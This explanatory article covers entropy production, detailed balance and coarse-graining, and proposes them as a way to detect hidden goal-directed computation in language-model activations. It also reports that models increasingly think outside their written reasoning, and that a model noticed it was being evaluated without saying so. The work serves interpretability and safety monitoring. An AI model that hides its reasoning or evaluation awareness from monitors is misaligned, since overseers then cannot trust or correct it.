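# Detecting hidden goal-directed computation from irreversibility in partially observed AI activations

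## Entropy production, detailed balance and the proposed use on AI activations

Entropy production measures how different a process looks when its history runs backwards. A film of ink spreading through water looks wrong in reverse, even to a viewer who knows nothing about molecules, while a film of dust grains jittering in still water looks the same either way. Matter left to itself settles into thermal equilibrium, where no statistic separates past from future. Biologists can therefore infer that if a visible part of a cell moves differently forwards and backwards, something must be powering it, even when the microscope shows none of the machinery. *In-vivo entropy production of A. subaru* (Fu, Dobson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of certain protrusions on a bacterium. The method can show that they are more like arms, which have muscles, than like hairs.

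The same reasoning might apply to artificial neural networks. Researchers can record every number inside a network but can interpret only some of them, and the rest could contain computation that pushes the network towards an outcome nobody intended. The proposal is to treat the interpretable part as a biologist treats the visible part of a cell, by checking whether its statistics show a direction of time and inferring unseen driving if they do. The mathematics is solid, but its application to neural networks is a conjecture, and most of the difficulties come from the differences between networks and cells.

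### What researchers can read in a network's activations

An activation is a number that a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. Most current language models are transformers, which pass a long list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) through a stack of layers. In the notation of *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025), the hidden state after layer ℓ is

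h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + F(h(ℓ−1)),

where F stands for everything the layer computes and adds. For a text of S tokens and a network of width d, each layer's hidden state holds S × d activations. A thousand tokens in a network of width 4,096 make about four million numbers per layer.

Anyone who runs the model can record these numbers, but lists of raw numbers are opaque to a human reader, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) observe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The oldest way to interpret them is with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a chosen property, such as the language of a text, from the activations. A successful probe picks out a direction in activation space along which the property varies. However, a probe finds only the properties its designer thought to look for. *Deep Sequence Modeling with Quantum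 Dynamics* (2026) also points out that a probe can show that information is decodable from a hidden state without revealing the process that put it there.

Sparse autoencoders, which Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes as a valuable tool, do not require a list of properties in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Many entries match a recognisable concept, but some are hard to interpret, and the sum does not reproduce the vector exactly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. Before the release of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, their tool found cases in which the model registered that it was being evaluated but did not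 say so in writing. This method also misses any information that the description leaves out.

Each of these methods therefore splits the activations into interpreted and uninterpreted parts. The uninterpreted part is "unobserved" only in the sense that its meaning is unknown, since the researcher has a complete record of the activations. This is an advantage over a biologist inferring a hidden motor, who often has no measurement of the motor at all. The AI researcher can investigate a suspicion about the uninterpreted activations by altering them and watching what changes.

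The reason to want such a tool now is that the easier ways of monitoring a model are getting worse. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from fully decomposing networks towards nearer-term safety work, in part because models now do more of their thinking outside their written reasoning, which makes it more urgent to inspect activations directly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated, according to Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*.

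### Currents, loops and detailed balance

A trajectory is a sequence of states in a specified order. In a network, the order might run across layers, tokens or time steps. The choice matters a lot, but the definitions are the same for all three.

The simplest random trajectories come from a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present state. A chain in state i jumps to state j at rate w(i→j). The chain is stationary when the probability π(i) of finding it in each state i stays constant over time, even though it keeps jumping between states.

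In a stationary chain, jumps from i to j occur with a long-run frequency of π(i)w(i→j). Subtract the frequency of the opposite jump and the result is the probability current from i to j. Stationarity requires only that probability enters each state as fast as it leaves. Detailed balance is a stricter condition, under which every transition is as frequent as its reverse,

π(i)w(i→j) = π(j)w(j→i),

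and every current is zero. A busy roundabout shows the gap between the two. Cars arrive as fast as they leave, so the number on each stretch holds steady through the rush hour, and all of them are going round the same way.

Since probability cannot pile up anywhere in a stationary chain, any current has to run in closed loops, and one can test the loops directly. The cycle affinity of a loop is the sum, around it, of the logarithms of the ratios of forward to backward rates. For a loop through states A, B and C it is

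ln [w(A→B)/w(B→A)] + ln [w(B→C)/w(C→B)] + ln [w(C→A)/w(A→C)].

By Kolmogorov's loop criterion, a chain in which every possible jump has a possible reverse satisfies detailed balance exactly when this sum is zero for every loop. If detailed balance holds, we can multiply its equations together around a loop. Each stationary probability appears once on both sides and cancels, so the product of the forward rates equals the product of the backward rates. Conversely, if the sum is zero for every loop, we can start from a reference state and assign a probability to every other state by multiplying rate ratios along a route to it. Every route gives the same answer, and the resulting probabilities satisfy detailed balance.

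The criterion is convenient because it needs only the rates and not the stationary probabilities. It implies that a chain with no loops, such as a line of states, satisfies detailed balance in its stationary state however lopsided its rates are. Physicists use "driving" to mean a push that keeps going round a loop. A marble in a bowl is pushed strongly towards the bottom but is not driven in this sense, and its jitter once it has settled is perfectly reversible.

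### Entropy production and a three-state ring

A current shows that a process has a direction, and entropy production measures how pronounced the direction is. Compare the probability that the process generates a particular trajectory with the probability that it generates the same trajectory in reverse order. Entropy production is the average logarithm of that ratio per unit time, taken over long trajectories:

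σ = (1/T) × average of ln [P(trajectory) / P(reversed trajectory)].

This average is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far a distribution P departs from another distribution Q. It is defined as D(P‖Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q), summed over all outcomes. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and one bit is 0.693 nats. If someone receives a recording of the process without knowing whether it is playing forwards, entropy production is the average rate at which the recording provides evidence for the true direction.

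For a stationary Markov chain the average over whole trajectories collapses into a sum over pairs of states, which both Fu and colleagues and Ehrich (2021), in *Tightest bound on hidden entropy production from partially observed dynamics*, write down in equivalent forms. With J(i→j) for the frequency π(i)w(i→j), it is

σ = sum over pairs of [J(i→j) − J(j→i)] × ln [J(i→j) / J(j→i)].

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no term is negative, and the sum is zero only if every current is zero. Zero entropy production is therefore equivalent to detailed balance. Ehrich, too, requires that every possible jump have a possible reverse. Without that requirement, a single one-way transition makes the sum infinite, and deterministic software has many one-way transitions.

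Take three states on a ring, with rate p for every clockwise jump and rate q for every anticlockwise one. By symmetry the process spends a third of its time in each state. Clockwise jumps across any one link have frequency p/3 and anticlockwise jumps q/3, so the current is (p − q)/3 and the link contributes [(p − q)/3] ln(p/q). There are three links, which gives

σ = (p − q) ln(p/q).

For p = 2 and q = 1 this is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats (one bit) per unit time, and it is zero when p = q.

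Counting jumps along a trajectory gives the same entropy production rate. A trajectory with n clockwise and m anticlockwise jumps has a probability proportional to pⁿqᵐ. Reversal swaps the two counts, so the log ratio of the forward and reversed probabilities is (n − m) ln(p/q), and n − m grows by p − q per unit time on average. The rate also equals the loop's affinity times the average number of net turns per unit time. For p = 2 and q = 1, the affinity is 3 ln 2, about 2.08 nats, and the process averages a third of a net turn per unit time, so the rate is again 0.693 nats per unit time. Over three time units, the process averages one net turn, and the evidence for the correct direction averages ln 8, which corresponds to odds of eight to one.

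σ depends on both the bias and the pace. Doubling both rates doubles σ, because everything happens twice as fast. Keeping p at 2 and cutting q to 0.1 raises σ to 5.69 nats, and σ grows without limit as q approaches zero.

A ring with p = q jumps unpredictably but produces no entropy in this sense, so unpredictability and irreversibility are separate properties. The field's terminology can be confusing. Sagawa (2026), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models*, notes that other researchers have used "entropy production rate" for the average uncertainty of a language model's next-token predictions, which involves no time reversal. *Deep Sequence Modeling with Quantum Dynamics* uses "probability current" for a flow of probability between the internal dimensions of a quantum-inspired model.

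Activations vary continuously, so each state is a point in a space rather than one of three labels on a ring, and the current is an arrow at every point. *A microscopic heat engine with many hidden variables* (Taye, 2026) gives the entropy production for a continuous diffusion, in which steady forces and random noise together move the state. It is the squared current in each direction, divided by the noise strength and the local probability density, then summed over all directions and integrated over all points. The entropy production is zero only if the current is zero everywhere. This is a demanding condition when there are thousands of directions, and finding no net flow along one of them gives very little information about the others.

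### Why a partial view gives a lower bound

Suppose now that an observer sees only part of each state, because some states look alike or some coordinates are missing. Physicists call any such loss of detail coarse-graining. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, covers all of it. If data come from one of two distributions, no processing of the data can make the two easier to tell apart: for any function f, the divergence between the distributions of f(X) is at most the divergence between the distributions of X. Let the two distributions be those of complete trajectories played forwards and backwards, and let f delete whatever the observer cannot see. Then

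σ(visible) ≤ σ(full).

Ehrich's proof splits the log ratio for the full trajectory into a log ratio for the visible trajectory and another for the hidden trajectory given the visible one. The average of the second ratio is a divergence, so it cannot be negative, and discarding it leaves a quantity no greater than the true entropy production.

The inequality requires the visible part to be a function of the full state at the same moment, so that hiding part of the state and then reversing time gives the same result as reversing first and then hiding. A readout with memory violates this condition. For example, suppose a meter jumps at each click of a Geiger counter and then decays. The clicks have no direction in time, but the meter's trace does, because it rises sharply and falls slowly. A transformer's activations at one token similarly depend on all the tokens before it. The inequality therefore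 still holds between the readable activations and the complete set of activations, but not between the activations and the text, so irreversible activations don't prove that the text is irreversible.

The bound can also be zero when the true entropy production is not. If B and C in the ring above are merged, the observer sees only "A" and "not A". The record then alternates between stays of independent lengths, so it has the same statistics forwards and backwards in time. The visible entropy production is exactly zero, while the true value is still 0.693. Milder losses are common. In Ehrich's worked example, a network of four states with two hidden, the visible jumps and waiting times together sometimes account for less than a tenth of the true entropy production. A positive visible value is therefore evidence of irreversibility in the whole system, but a value of zero doesn't rule it out.

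### Entropy production without heat

The name "entropy production" comes from thermodynamics, where a condition called local detailed balance relates the statistical quantity to heat. In the simplest case, a molecule's surroundings have a single temperature T and its states have no internal structure. The logarithm of the ratio of the forward to the backward rate of a jump then equals the heat the jump releases into the surroundings, divided by k_B T, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. If the three-state ring were a molecular motor at room temperature with p = 2 and q = 1, every clockwise jump would release k_B T ln 2 of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and the motor's average energy use could be calculated from the rates.

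No such condition relates the transition rates in a program to the power its chip uses. The rates are numbers in memory, and the chip's power use depends on its circuits and on how many operations it performs. If a computer simulates the ring with p = 2 and q = 1, and then with p = q = 1.5, both runs involve the same number of jumps and much the same arithmetic. The power draw will hardly change, although the simulated ring's entropy production falls from 0.693 to zero.

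Sagawa defines an entropy production for language models as the divergence between forward and reversed token sequences. He states that the framework does not impose local detailed balance and that its entropy production does not directly quantify the hardware's energy use or heat. If we treat the whole computer as a physical process and the tokens as a coarse-grained view of it, the data-processing inequality makes the tokens' irreversibility a correct but useless lower bound on the machine's physical entropy production.

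Fu and colleagues used a car to show how little measured irreversibility can reveal about a system's energy use. Their letter is dated 1 April and describes a Subaru as a large model organism, but it uses real data, with 134,600 readings of speed and engine revolutions over 324 minutes of driving. The irreversibility is roughly 0.5 bits per second. Multiplied by k_B T, this implies a power of at least 2 × 10⁻²¹ watts, while the fuel consumption implies about 70,000 watts. The bound holds, but it is 25 orders of magnitude below the power implied by fuel consumption. For neurons, a much more natural subject, they cite a published gap of eight orders of magnitude. They conclude that in systems like these the statistic needs a justification other than its relation to energy.

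Although nobody needs to estimate energy use from AI activations, losing the heat interpretation matters because it removes the physical reason to expect reversibility by default. A passive filament in a cell settles into equilibrium if nothing drives it, so irreversibility in its motion is surprising. Computer programs have no such tendency towards detailed balance. Irreversibility in a network is therefore less surprising, since there is no general reason to expect even a network without hidden goal-directed computation to look reversible.

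### The three inferences in the proposal

Inferring a hidden goal from a statistic of activations takes three steps: from visible irreversibility to hidden driving, from hidden driving to uninterpreted computation, and from that computation to a goal. Each step rests on a different kind of support, and a reader can accept any one of them and reject the next.

Hidden driving means unobserved dynamics that keep a system out of detailed balance. By the data-processing inequality, if the readable activations are irreversible, so is the complete process. The cause need not lie in the unread part, however, because the readable features could cycle around a ring on their own, with p = 2 and q = 1. To attribute irreversibility to something unobserved, a researcher needs a model of how the readable features would behave on their own, and must then find more irreversibility than the model can account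 for. In the cell experiments, that model comes from physics, but for a network someone has to build it.

Even if something outside the readable features is driving them, it may not be the network's own computation. It could be the input, because the order of text matters. Stories usually put causes before effects, and reversed sentences are gibberish. Sagawa names two candidates for the hidden state behind a language model's tokens, the physical state of the hardware and the state of the real-world process that the text describes. A model reading about an egg that falls and breaks may pass through an irreversible sequence of activations merely because breaking an egg is irreversible. The driver could also be computation inside the network that researchers already understand but that their chosen features leave out. Researchers would have to rule out such sources before attributing the irreversibility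 to uninterpreted computation.

Whether steering is evidence of a goal depends on how a goal is defined. Steering is any internal influence that pushes activations towards particular states. Goal-directed computation is narrower. It selects outputs because they lead towards some outcome, and it adjusts when circumstances change. Training can produce steering without any sign of goal-directed computation. *Emergence of Nonequilibrium Latent Cycles in Unsupervised Generative Modeling* (2025) describes a two-layer network, trained only to maximize the likelihood of its data, that developed irreversible currents and cycles among its internal states. As a result, its samples alternated regularly between digits. Something in that network keeps its state cycling, but a definition of "goal" that included this would be too broad to be useful. A system can also pursue an outcome without producing any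 irreversible current.

No one appears to have published a test of the whole chain. A fair test would compare two networks on the same inputs, one with a goal that the experimenters had planted and could verify, and a twin trained without that goal. It would measure whether features that do not themselves encode the goal are more irreversible in the first network.

Most of the existing work under similar names does not study activations. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reviews work on a network's weights, the parameters that training adjusts. It explains that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, can keep the weights circulating in probability currents even after the network's error has levelled off. *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (2026) proves that four ways of defining the irreversibility of training agree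 to leading order in the size of the training step, and remarks that the meaning of entropy production in deep learning had until then been unclear. Neither result carries over to activations, because a trained model's weights are fixed while its activations change with every input. Sagawa's measurements use a trained model, the older language model GPT-2, but they concern the probabilities it assigns to text, not its activations.

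## Turning activations into a process with a direction of time

A recording of a transformer's activations is a grid of hidden states, indexed by layer and token, and the researcher has to choose which direction to treat as time. The standard irreversibility tests assume a process that moves at random, follows the same rule at every step and has settled into a stationary state. A jittering filament in a cell nearly meets all three conditions, but most ways of treating a language model as a process fail at least one.

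### Layers and tokens

*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of trajectory in a transformer. A vertical trajectory follows one token through the layers of a single forward pass. A horizontal trajectory follows the newest token's hidden state at one layer as the model generates text.

On the vertical axis, the state is the hidden state after each layer. Once the text is fixed, nothing is random apart from small rounding differences between runs. Every layer has its own weights, so the rule changes at every step, and in many models the pass ends after a few dozen steps at most. The process has no stationary state, so detailed balance, which is a property of stationary states, doesn't apply. One can still compare forward and reversed path probabilities, but the reversed process must use the layers' rules in the opposite order, and a mistake there creates irreversibility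 of its own. Hidden states also grow in magnitude with depth, as *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) points out, so the magnitudes alone reveal which way the layers run, whatever the network is computing.

On the horizontal axis, the weights are the same at every step and there is a real source of randomness. When the model generates text, it turns its last hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random unless the user has set it to always take the most probable. When the model reads existing text, the randomness comes from whoever wrote the text. Stationarity is doubtful in both cases, because a prompt differs from an answer and the context gets longer with every token. Jaca and colleagues deal with the growing context by defining the state as a window of the latest hidden states and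 dropping the oldest at each step, which gives a state of fixed size and an unchanging rule. A long generation might then settle into steady statistics, but this would need to be tested.

### Ticks of a recurrent network and steps of an agent

A recurrent network repeatedly applies the same weights to its own state, and each application is one time step. Some recurrent networks are random by design. In the associative memories of *Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics of Associative Memory Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), each unit takes one of two values with a probability that depends on its input, so any flip can also happen in reverse. *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks* (2026) builds a noisy oscillator into a network. The oscillator's entropy production depends on a frequency the researchers choose, so they know the correct value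 before they measure it. The mathematics of irreversibility suits these networks well, but they have little in common with a deployed language model.

Looped language models are a closer match because they pass the hidden state through the same block of layers several times before producing a token. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four of them for up to 128 loops. Some start from a random hidden state, but later updates are deterministic. In three of the models, the state quickly settled to a fixed point, while in the fourth, Ouro, it kept drifting.

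Each layer in the block has its own fixed point, so once the model settles, it passes through the same cycle of states on every loop. If a researcher records the state once per loop, the record is constant and therefore reversible. If the researcher changes only the recording interval and records the same computation after every layer, the states appear as A, B, C, A, B, C and never in the opposite order, so the entropy production is infinite.

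An agent here is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and builds each prompt from earlier results. *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's state as everything it retains from one step to the next, such as summaries, code and files. In the simplest experiment, the state was a single word. The model received a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A = 1 and Z = 26) and had to produce another such word. Sampling made the outputs random, and the rule stayed the same throughout. GPT-5 Nano produced 645 valid words in about 20,000 generations. Of these, 630 were reachable from one another, so this part of the chain has a unique stationary distribution.

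This agent meets all three conditions, but its state contains no activations, so a test on it is a test of the model's behaviour. Many practical agents would fail the conditions. An agent that keeps a growing log never returns to an earlier state, and one that sends an email can't unsend it. Even the word game can become one-way when the model has strong preferences. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Song and colleagues counted 3,521 moves from TURKEY to ATTITUDE and none back. If the zero count is read as a zero probability, the entropy production is infinite.

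### Why deterministic updates make entropy production infinite

Suppose a network always moves from state h to state f(h). The forward step then has probability one. The reverse step, from f(h) back to h, can occur only if f(f(h)) = h, which means that h is a fixed point or that the network alternates between h and f(h). Otherwise the reverse step has probability zero, and the logarithm of the ratio of forward to reverse probability is infinite.

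Random tokens do not solve the problem, because the hidden state is still a deterministic function of the tokens. Sagawa shows this with a two-step example. The hidden state starts at zero, and each token y updates it by the rule

φ(h, y) = 2h + 3y.

Tokens y₁ and y₂ produce the hidden states 3y₁ and then 6y₁ + 3y₂. The same tokens in reverse order produce 3y₂ and then 6y₂ + 3y₁. With y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 2, the forward run gives 3 and 12, while the reversed run gives 6 and 15, so reversing the tokens does not reverse the sequence of hidden states. To get from 12 back to 3, the next token would have to be −7. Sagawa concludes that the forward and backward transitions of the hidden state generally have no outcomes in common, so entropy production defined on hidden states may diverge even when the entropy production of the tokens is finite.

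The hidden state in this example grows at every step, but a hidden state can be irreversible without growing. Suppose the rule is h/2 + 3y instead, and a fair coin decides whether each token y is 1 or 2. In the long run h has a stationary distribution, spread evenly between 6 and 12, and the sequence of coin flips has no direction in time. Yet a token of 1 takes the state from 8.2 to 7.1, and the only possible next states are then 6.55 and 9.55, so the step cannot be reversed. Like the meter attached to the Geiger counter, the hidden state depends only on past inputs, and here that makes its entropy production infinite.

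Transformers are in the same position. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, different prompts lead to different hidden states. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reports that GPT-2 meets those conditions. An exact hidden state therefore identifies the whole text so far, including its length. Since the text only gets longer, no step happens in reverse. Any such transformer has infinite entropy production along the token axis, whether or not it contains a hidden goal, so unmodified entropy production can't distinguish two such networks.

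### What each remedy does to the question

One solution is to define irreversibility on the sampled tokens alone, ignoring the hidden states. Sagawa feeds a text and its reversal to the same model and takes the difference between their log probabilities. The difference is finite because the model gives every token a probability above zero. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) defines the corresponding divergence per token and argues that it is positive for human language. This divergence is zero in the coin example, as it should be. Reversing the order of tokens turns "This is a book" into "book a is This", so Sagawa also reverses the order of sentences while leaving each sentence intact. That version is less sensitive to grammar and more sensitive to the order of events.

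With either kind of reversal, the score now depends only on the probabilities the network assigns to texts. Two networks that assign the same probability to every text therefore receive the same score, even if one computes those probabilities by elaborate planning and the other by looking up answers in a table. This is a serious drawback in a method meant to find hidden computation.

Another remedy keeps the activations and treats variation across inputs as noise. When many texts run through a network, similar states at one layer lead to somewhat different states at the next because the contexts differ. Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear and Does Not Descend*, applied this idea to the layers of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. For each token in the vocabulary, Quemy averaged the hidden states at all positions where that token came next, which gave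 25,268 trajectories of thirteen states each. Quemy then fitted a drift for every layer, meaning the average step from a given state, and treated the remaining variation as noise.

Simulations from the fitted model showed that much of this noise was correlated from layer to layer. With fresh noise at every layer, the spread of the simulated tokens halfway through the network was only 0.53 times the real value. When Quemy instead gave each simulated token the noise from a single real token, in its original order, the spread was 0.93 to 1.19 times the real value at every layer except the last. What the model treated as noise probably included lasting differences between tokens, which independent noise at each layer does not reproduce.

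This remedy changes the question to whether a population of inputs, described by a fitted model, has a direction in time. The answer depends on the choice of texts and on the model. In the coin example, the best straight-line fit predicts a next state of h/2 + 4.5, with errors of plus or minus 1.5. If the researcher models those errors as Gaussian noise, the fitted process has zero entropy production, even though the exact value was infinite. The fitted value is zero because every stationary Gaussian process in one variable is reversible.

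A researcher can also add noise so that every move becomes possible in both directions. *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* adds hypothetical noise to training steps, whose reversals often have zero probability too, and multiplies the entropy production by the noise variance. This product approaches a finite limit as the noise shrinks to zero. *A Path-Space Formulation of Prediction in World Models* (Kim, 2026) instead keeps the noise at a fixed strength D in small attention-based models and divides the mean squared speed of circulation by D.

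How much the choice of noise strength D matters depends on the motion. If the state spirals towards a point, turning at angular speed ω and decaying at rate a, the entropy production rate is 2ω²/a for any D. Stronger noise directly lowers the rate, but it also makes the state wander further out, which raises the rate by the same factor. If the state circles at a fixed radius r, the rate is about ω²r²/D when the noise is weak, so cutting D tenfold raises the rate tenfold. In this second case, a researcher could get almost any number by choosing D. The result describes the network with noise added, and comparing two networks requires noise of the same size relative to their activations.

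The last remedy is to merge states, replacing exact activations with a few labels so that a trajectory can revisit them. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) takes a related approach. It keeps hidden states only at the level of sentences, projects them into fewer dimensions, and then fits a drift and noise. After merging, whether the record has a direction can depend on the chosen resolution. In the coin example, if the researcher records only whether h is below or above 9, the label always matches the latest token, so the record is a series of fair coin flips with zero entropy production. If the researcher instead divides the range into four equal parts, the state sometimes moves from the second quarter to the first but never from the first to the second, so the entropy production is infinite again.

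The inequality σ(visible) ≤ σ(full) still holds when labels are merged, but it places no limit on σ(visible) when σ(full) is infinite. Comparing a network that has a planted goal with its goal-free twin would still be informative, provided both get the same labels and inputs.

### How far back a transformer's state depends on the past

A researcher will usually want to fit a first-order Markov model, in which the next state depends only on the present one. This is an approximation for transformers, because attention lets each token draw on stored results from every earlier token. Sagawa notes that one generally can't compute a transformer's new hidden state from the previous hidden state and the new token alone, though one can in an ordinary recurrent network. Including all the stored results in the state restores the Markov property, but then the state grows with every token and never repeats.

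However, if an exact hidden state identifies all the earlier text, as in the injectivity result, one could in principle recover that text, add the new token and run the model again. Formally, then, the exact hidden state and the next token together determine the next hidden state. This is little help in practice, because the necessary information may lie in the fine detail of thousands of numbers, and a projection onto a few readable features will discard most of that detail.

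Kim (2026), in *Path-Measure Dynamics of Attention-Driven World Models*, works out when the approximation is reasonable. The relevant quantity is

ε = memory time / dynamical time,

where the memory time is how far back attention effectively reaches and the dynamical time is how long the state takes to change appreciably. For the class of memory Kim analyses, the Markov description emerges as ε becomes small. A feature that tracks the topic of a long document might qualify if attention mostly reaches back a few words. A feature that switches off when a quotation closes, 500 tokens after it opened, would not.

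Kim's companion paper also gives a practical check, which is to estimate the average next step from the present state alone, estimate it again using earlier states as well, and compare the two. Kim leaves measuring ε in trained models to future work. The check is especially important when looking for hidden steering, because a network could store a plan in the activations of early tokens and use it much later. A first-order model of the readable features would leave out that dependence.

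| Time axis | Source of randomness | Stationary state | Usable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in one forward pass | None for a fixed text; variation across inputs can stand in for it | No, since every layer has its own rule | Compare fitted layer-to-layer motion in matched networks; detailed balance does not apply |
| Successive tokens | Sampling, or the choice of text | Approximate at best, in long texts with a fixed window | Compare forward and reversed text probabilities, or test merged activations after checking for memory |
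| Ticks of a recurrent network | Built-in noise, or only a random starting state | Often, with built-in noise; looped language models may settle to a fixed point | Measure currents and cycle affinities if noise is built in; otherwise add noise and vary its strength |
| Steps of an agent | The language model's sampling | Possible if states recur; impossible with a growing log | Count transitions and test closed loops |

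## Tests for probability currents in cells and brains

Biophysicists also look for currents by counting transitions, but a cell's shape varies continuously, as a network's activations do, so there are no ready-made states to count transitions between. Battle, Broedersz and colleagues (2016), in *Broken detailed balance at mesoscopic scales in active biological systems*, introduced a method that solves this problem using only a video. They tried it on a structure that clearly has motors and on one whose movement looks like random jitter. Neuroscientists have since run related tests on brains and retinas. These tests are the closest precedents for testing a neural network, because the tissue computes and the experimenter sees only part of its activity.

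### Counting crossings between boxes

The analyst first chooses two observables, such as how strongly a filament bends at two different wavelengths. One observable is too few, because a stationary diffusion along a line cannot circulate. With two, each video frame becomes a point in a plane, and the video becomes a trajectory in that plane.

The analyst then divides the plane into equal rectangular boxes and treats each box as a state. Gnesotto, Mura and colleagues (2017), in *Broken detailed balance and non-equilibrium dynamics in living systems*, set out the calculation. The share of time the trajectory spends in a box estimates that box's probability. The net rate from box α to a neighbouring box β is

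[N(α→β) − N(β→α)] / T,

where N counts the crossings in each direction and T is the length of the recording. If the trajectory skips a box between frames, the analyst interpolates the missing crossings. The interpolation has to treat both directions of time alike, or it will create an asymmetry of its own. Averaging the net rates across a box's left and right sides gives the horizontal part of the current through it, and the other two sides give the vertical part. The result is a map of arrows, and in a driven system the arrows line up into loops.

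A finite recording gives non-zero arrows even at equilibrium, just as a fair coin seldom lands heads exactly half the time. Suppose a trajectory crosses a boundary 60 times to the right and 40 times to the left in 100 seconds. The net rate is 0.2 crossings per second to the right. If the crossings were independent, the standard error would be about 0.1 per second, so this arrow alone would be weak evidence of a current.

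Real crossings are correlated, because a state that has just crossed a boundary often crosses straight back. Analysts therefore estimate the errors by bootstrapping. They list every transition in the recording, draw from the list at random with replacement until they have a new list of the same length, and recalculate all the arrows. Repeating this many times shows how much each arrow varies by chance. Gnesotto and colleagues advise drawing runs of consecutive transitions to preserve the correlations. Their error bars shrank substantially when they drew pairs instead of single transitions, and longer runs changed them little.

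They also tried the test on a simulation whose currents they could calculate exactly. Two beads sit in a liquid, and springs join them to each other and to fixed walls. With both beads at the same temperature, the currents vanished. With one bead five times as hot as the other, each bead's trace looked like ordinary jitter, but the map showed clear circulation. In both cases, the estimated currents differed from the exact ones by about one error bar on average.

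Choosing which two observables to plot is harder. *Broken Detailed Balance of Filament Dynamics in Active Networks* (2016) develops the theory for a filament driven by molecular motors. A current appears between two bending modes only if the motors drive both modes together and the modes relax at different speeds. Highly correlated pairs are good candidates, but the theory doesn't predict which pair will show the largest current. Averaging over many filaments should remove the current, even though motors are driving every filament. Pooling activations from many prompts could likewise cancel a current if it circulates one way on some prompts and the other way on the rest.

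### Beating flagella, jittering cilia and crawling cells

Battle and colleagues examined flagella from the alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*. A flagellum is a whip-like structure that beats because a motor protein, dynein, slides its internal filaments past one another. The team described its shape by the amplitudes of its three simplest bending modes and found coherently circulating currents. Because the beating is already visible on video, this was mainly a check that the method detects driving where it exists.

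The primary cilium, a hair-like sensor on kidney cells, was a harder case. In *Large-scale violation of detailed balance in biological systems*, Broedersz, Battle and Fakhri describe its fluctuations as difficult to tell apart from Brownian motion, the jitter that heat alone produces. But when they plotted the cilium's angle against its curvature, they found significant circulating currents, which means that something that uses energy was moving it. The currents do not show which proteins supplied the force or whether the movement helped the cell.

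*Inferring cell state by quantitative motility analysis reveals a dynamic state system* applies a version of the test to whole crawling cells. Simulated cells that changed their style of movement, the positive control, broke detailed balance, while those with a fixed style, the negative control, did not. Among real cells, muscle stem cells broke it, but fibroblasts and myoblasts, which are more mature muscle precursors, did not. The result depended on timescale, because the stem cells also appeared to satisfy detailed balance when the observation windows overlapped so much that the first and last were only 13 minutes apart.

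The stem cells were activating during the recording, which complicates the interpretation. If many cells change from one style of movement to another and few change back, transitions in one direction will outnumber the reverse even if no cell goes round a loop. This surplus would be evidence of change over time, but not of a stationary current.

### The two-variable linear case

If the motion is close to linear, a short formula can replace the boxes. Let z be a pair of observables, each measured from its average, and suppose that

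dz = −Az dt + √(2D) dW,

where A is a two-by-two matrix and dW is random noise, independent in the two coordinates and with the same strength D in both. The entries A11 and A22 set how quickly each coordinate returns to its average when left alone. A12 is the influence of the second coordinate on the first, and A21 is the influence of the first on the second. Provided that A pulls the state back towards the average, the process becomes stationary, and its entropy production is

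σ = (A12 − A21)² / (A11 + A22).

It is zero only if A is symmetric (A12 = A21). The average motion is then straight down the slope of a bowl, like the marble in the earlier example.

The formula follows from the stationary covariance matrix C, which satisfies AC + CAᵀ = 2D·I, where I is the identity matrix. This makes AC − D·I antisymmetric, so in two dimensions it has only one independent entry, q. The current at z has velocity −(AC − D·I)C⁻¹z. Dividing its average squared speed by D gives σ = q² tr(C⁻¹)/D, where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The covariance equation also implies that A11 + A22 = D tr(C⁻¹) and A12 − A21 = q tr(C⁻¹), and substituting these into σ gives the formula.

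Take a state that decays towards its average at rate a while turning at angular speed w. Then A11 = A22 = a, A12 = w and A21 = −w, so

σ = (2w)² / 2a = 2w²/a.

A direct calculation gives the same result. The noise keeps the state at a mean squared distance of 2D/a from the centre, and the current carries it around the centre at a speed of w times its distance. The mean squared speed is therefore 2Dw²/a, and dividing by D gives 2w²/a, which does not depend on the noise strength.

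A process can also have a current even if it would not rotate without noise. Suppose the first variable influences the second with strength c, the second does not influence the first, and both decay at rate 1. Then σ = c²/2. With c = 2 this is 2 nats per unit time, the same as for a rotating process with a = w = 1. Two variables that influence each other equally have σ = 0, however strong the influence. The formula therefore measures how unequal the two influences are, and we can't tell from σ alone whether a process rotates or has only one-way influence.

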